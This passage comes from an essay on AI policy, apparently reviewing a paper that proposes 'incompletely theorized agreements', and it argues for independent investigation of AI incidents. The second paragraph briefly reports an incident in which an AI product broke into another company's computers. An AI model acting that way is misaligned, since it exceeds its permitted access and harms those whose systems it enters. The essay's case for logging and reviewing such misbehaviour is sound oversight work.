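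"Bridging the Gap: The Case for an 'Incompletely Theorized Agreement' on AI Policy" is better on the remedy than on the history. It borrows from constitutional law the idea of an agreement in which people support the same measure for different reasons, without settling their deeper dispute. Molecular manufacturing was well suited to such an agreement, because advocates of the technology and critics such as Keiper and Nordmann all wanted a feasibility study, though for different reasons. The National Research Council even recommended experiments, but very little funding followed. Agreement between rival camps is of limited use if neither controls a budget and a better-connected group would rather not know the result.

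Investigating AI incidents offers a similar opportunity. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on companies to log cases of misbehaviour systematically and to have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. People who fear extinction would want to learn how the motives behind such misbehaviour arise in training, and even people who think extinction is a fantasy would want to know why a company's product broke into another company's computers. Investigations would be useful even if nothing worse happened, and they could produce evidence that changes minds in either direction. For that, investigators need access that companies cannot withdraw when findings are embarrassing, and each side should say beforehand which findings would make it more or less worried.
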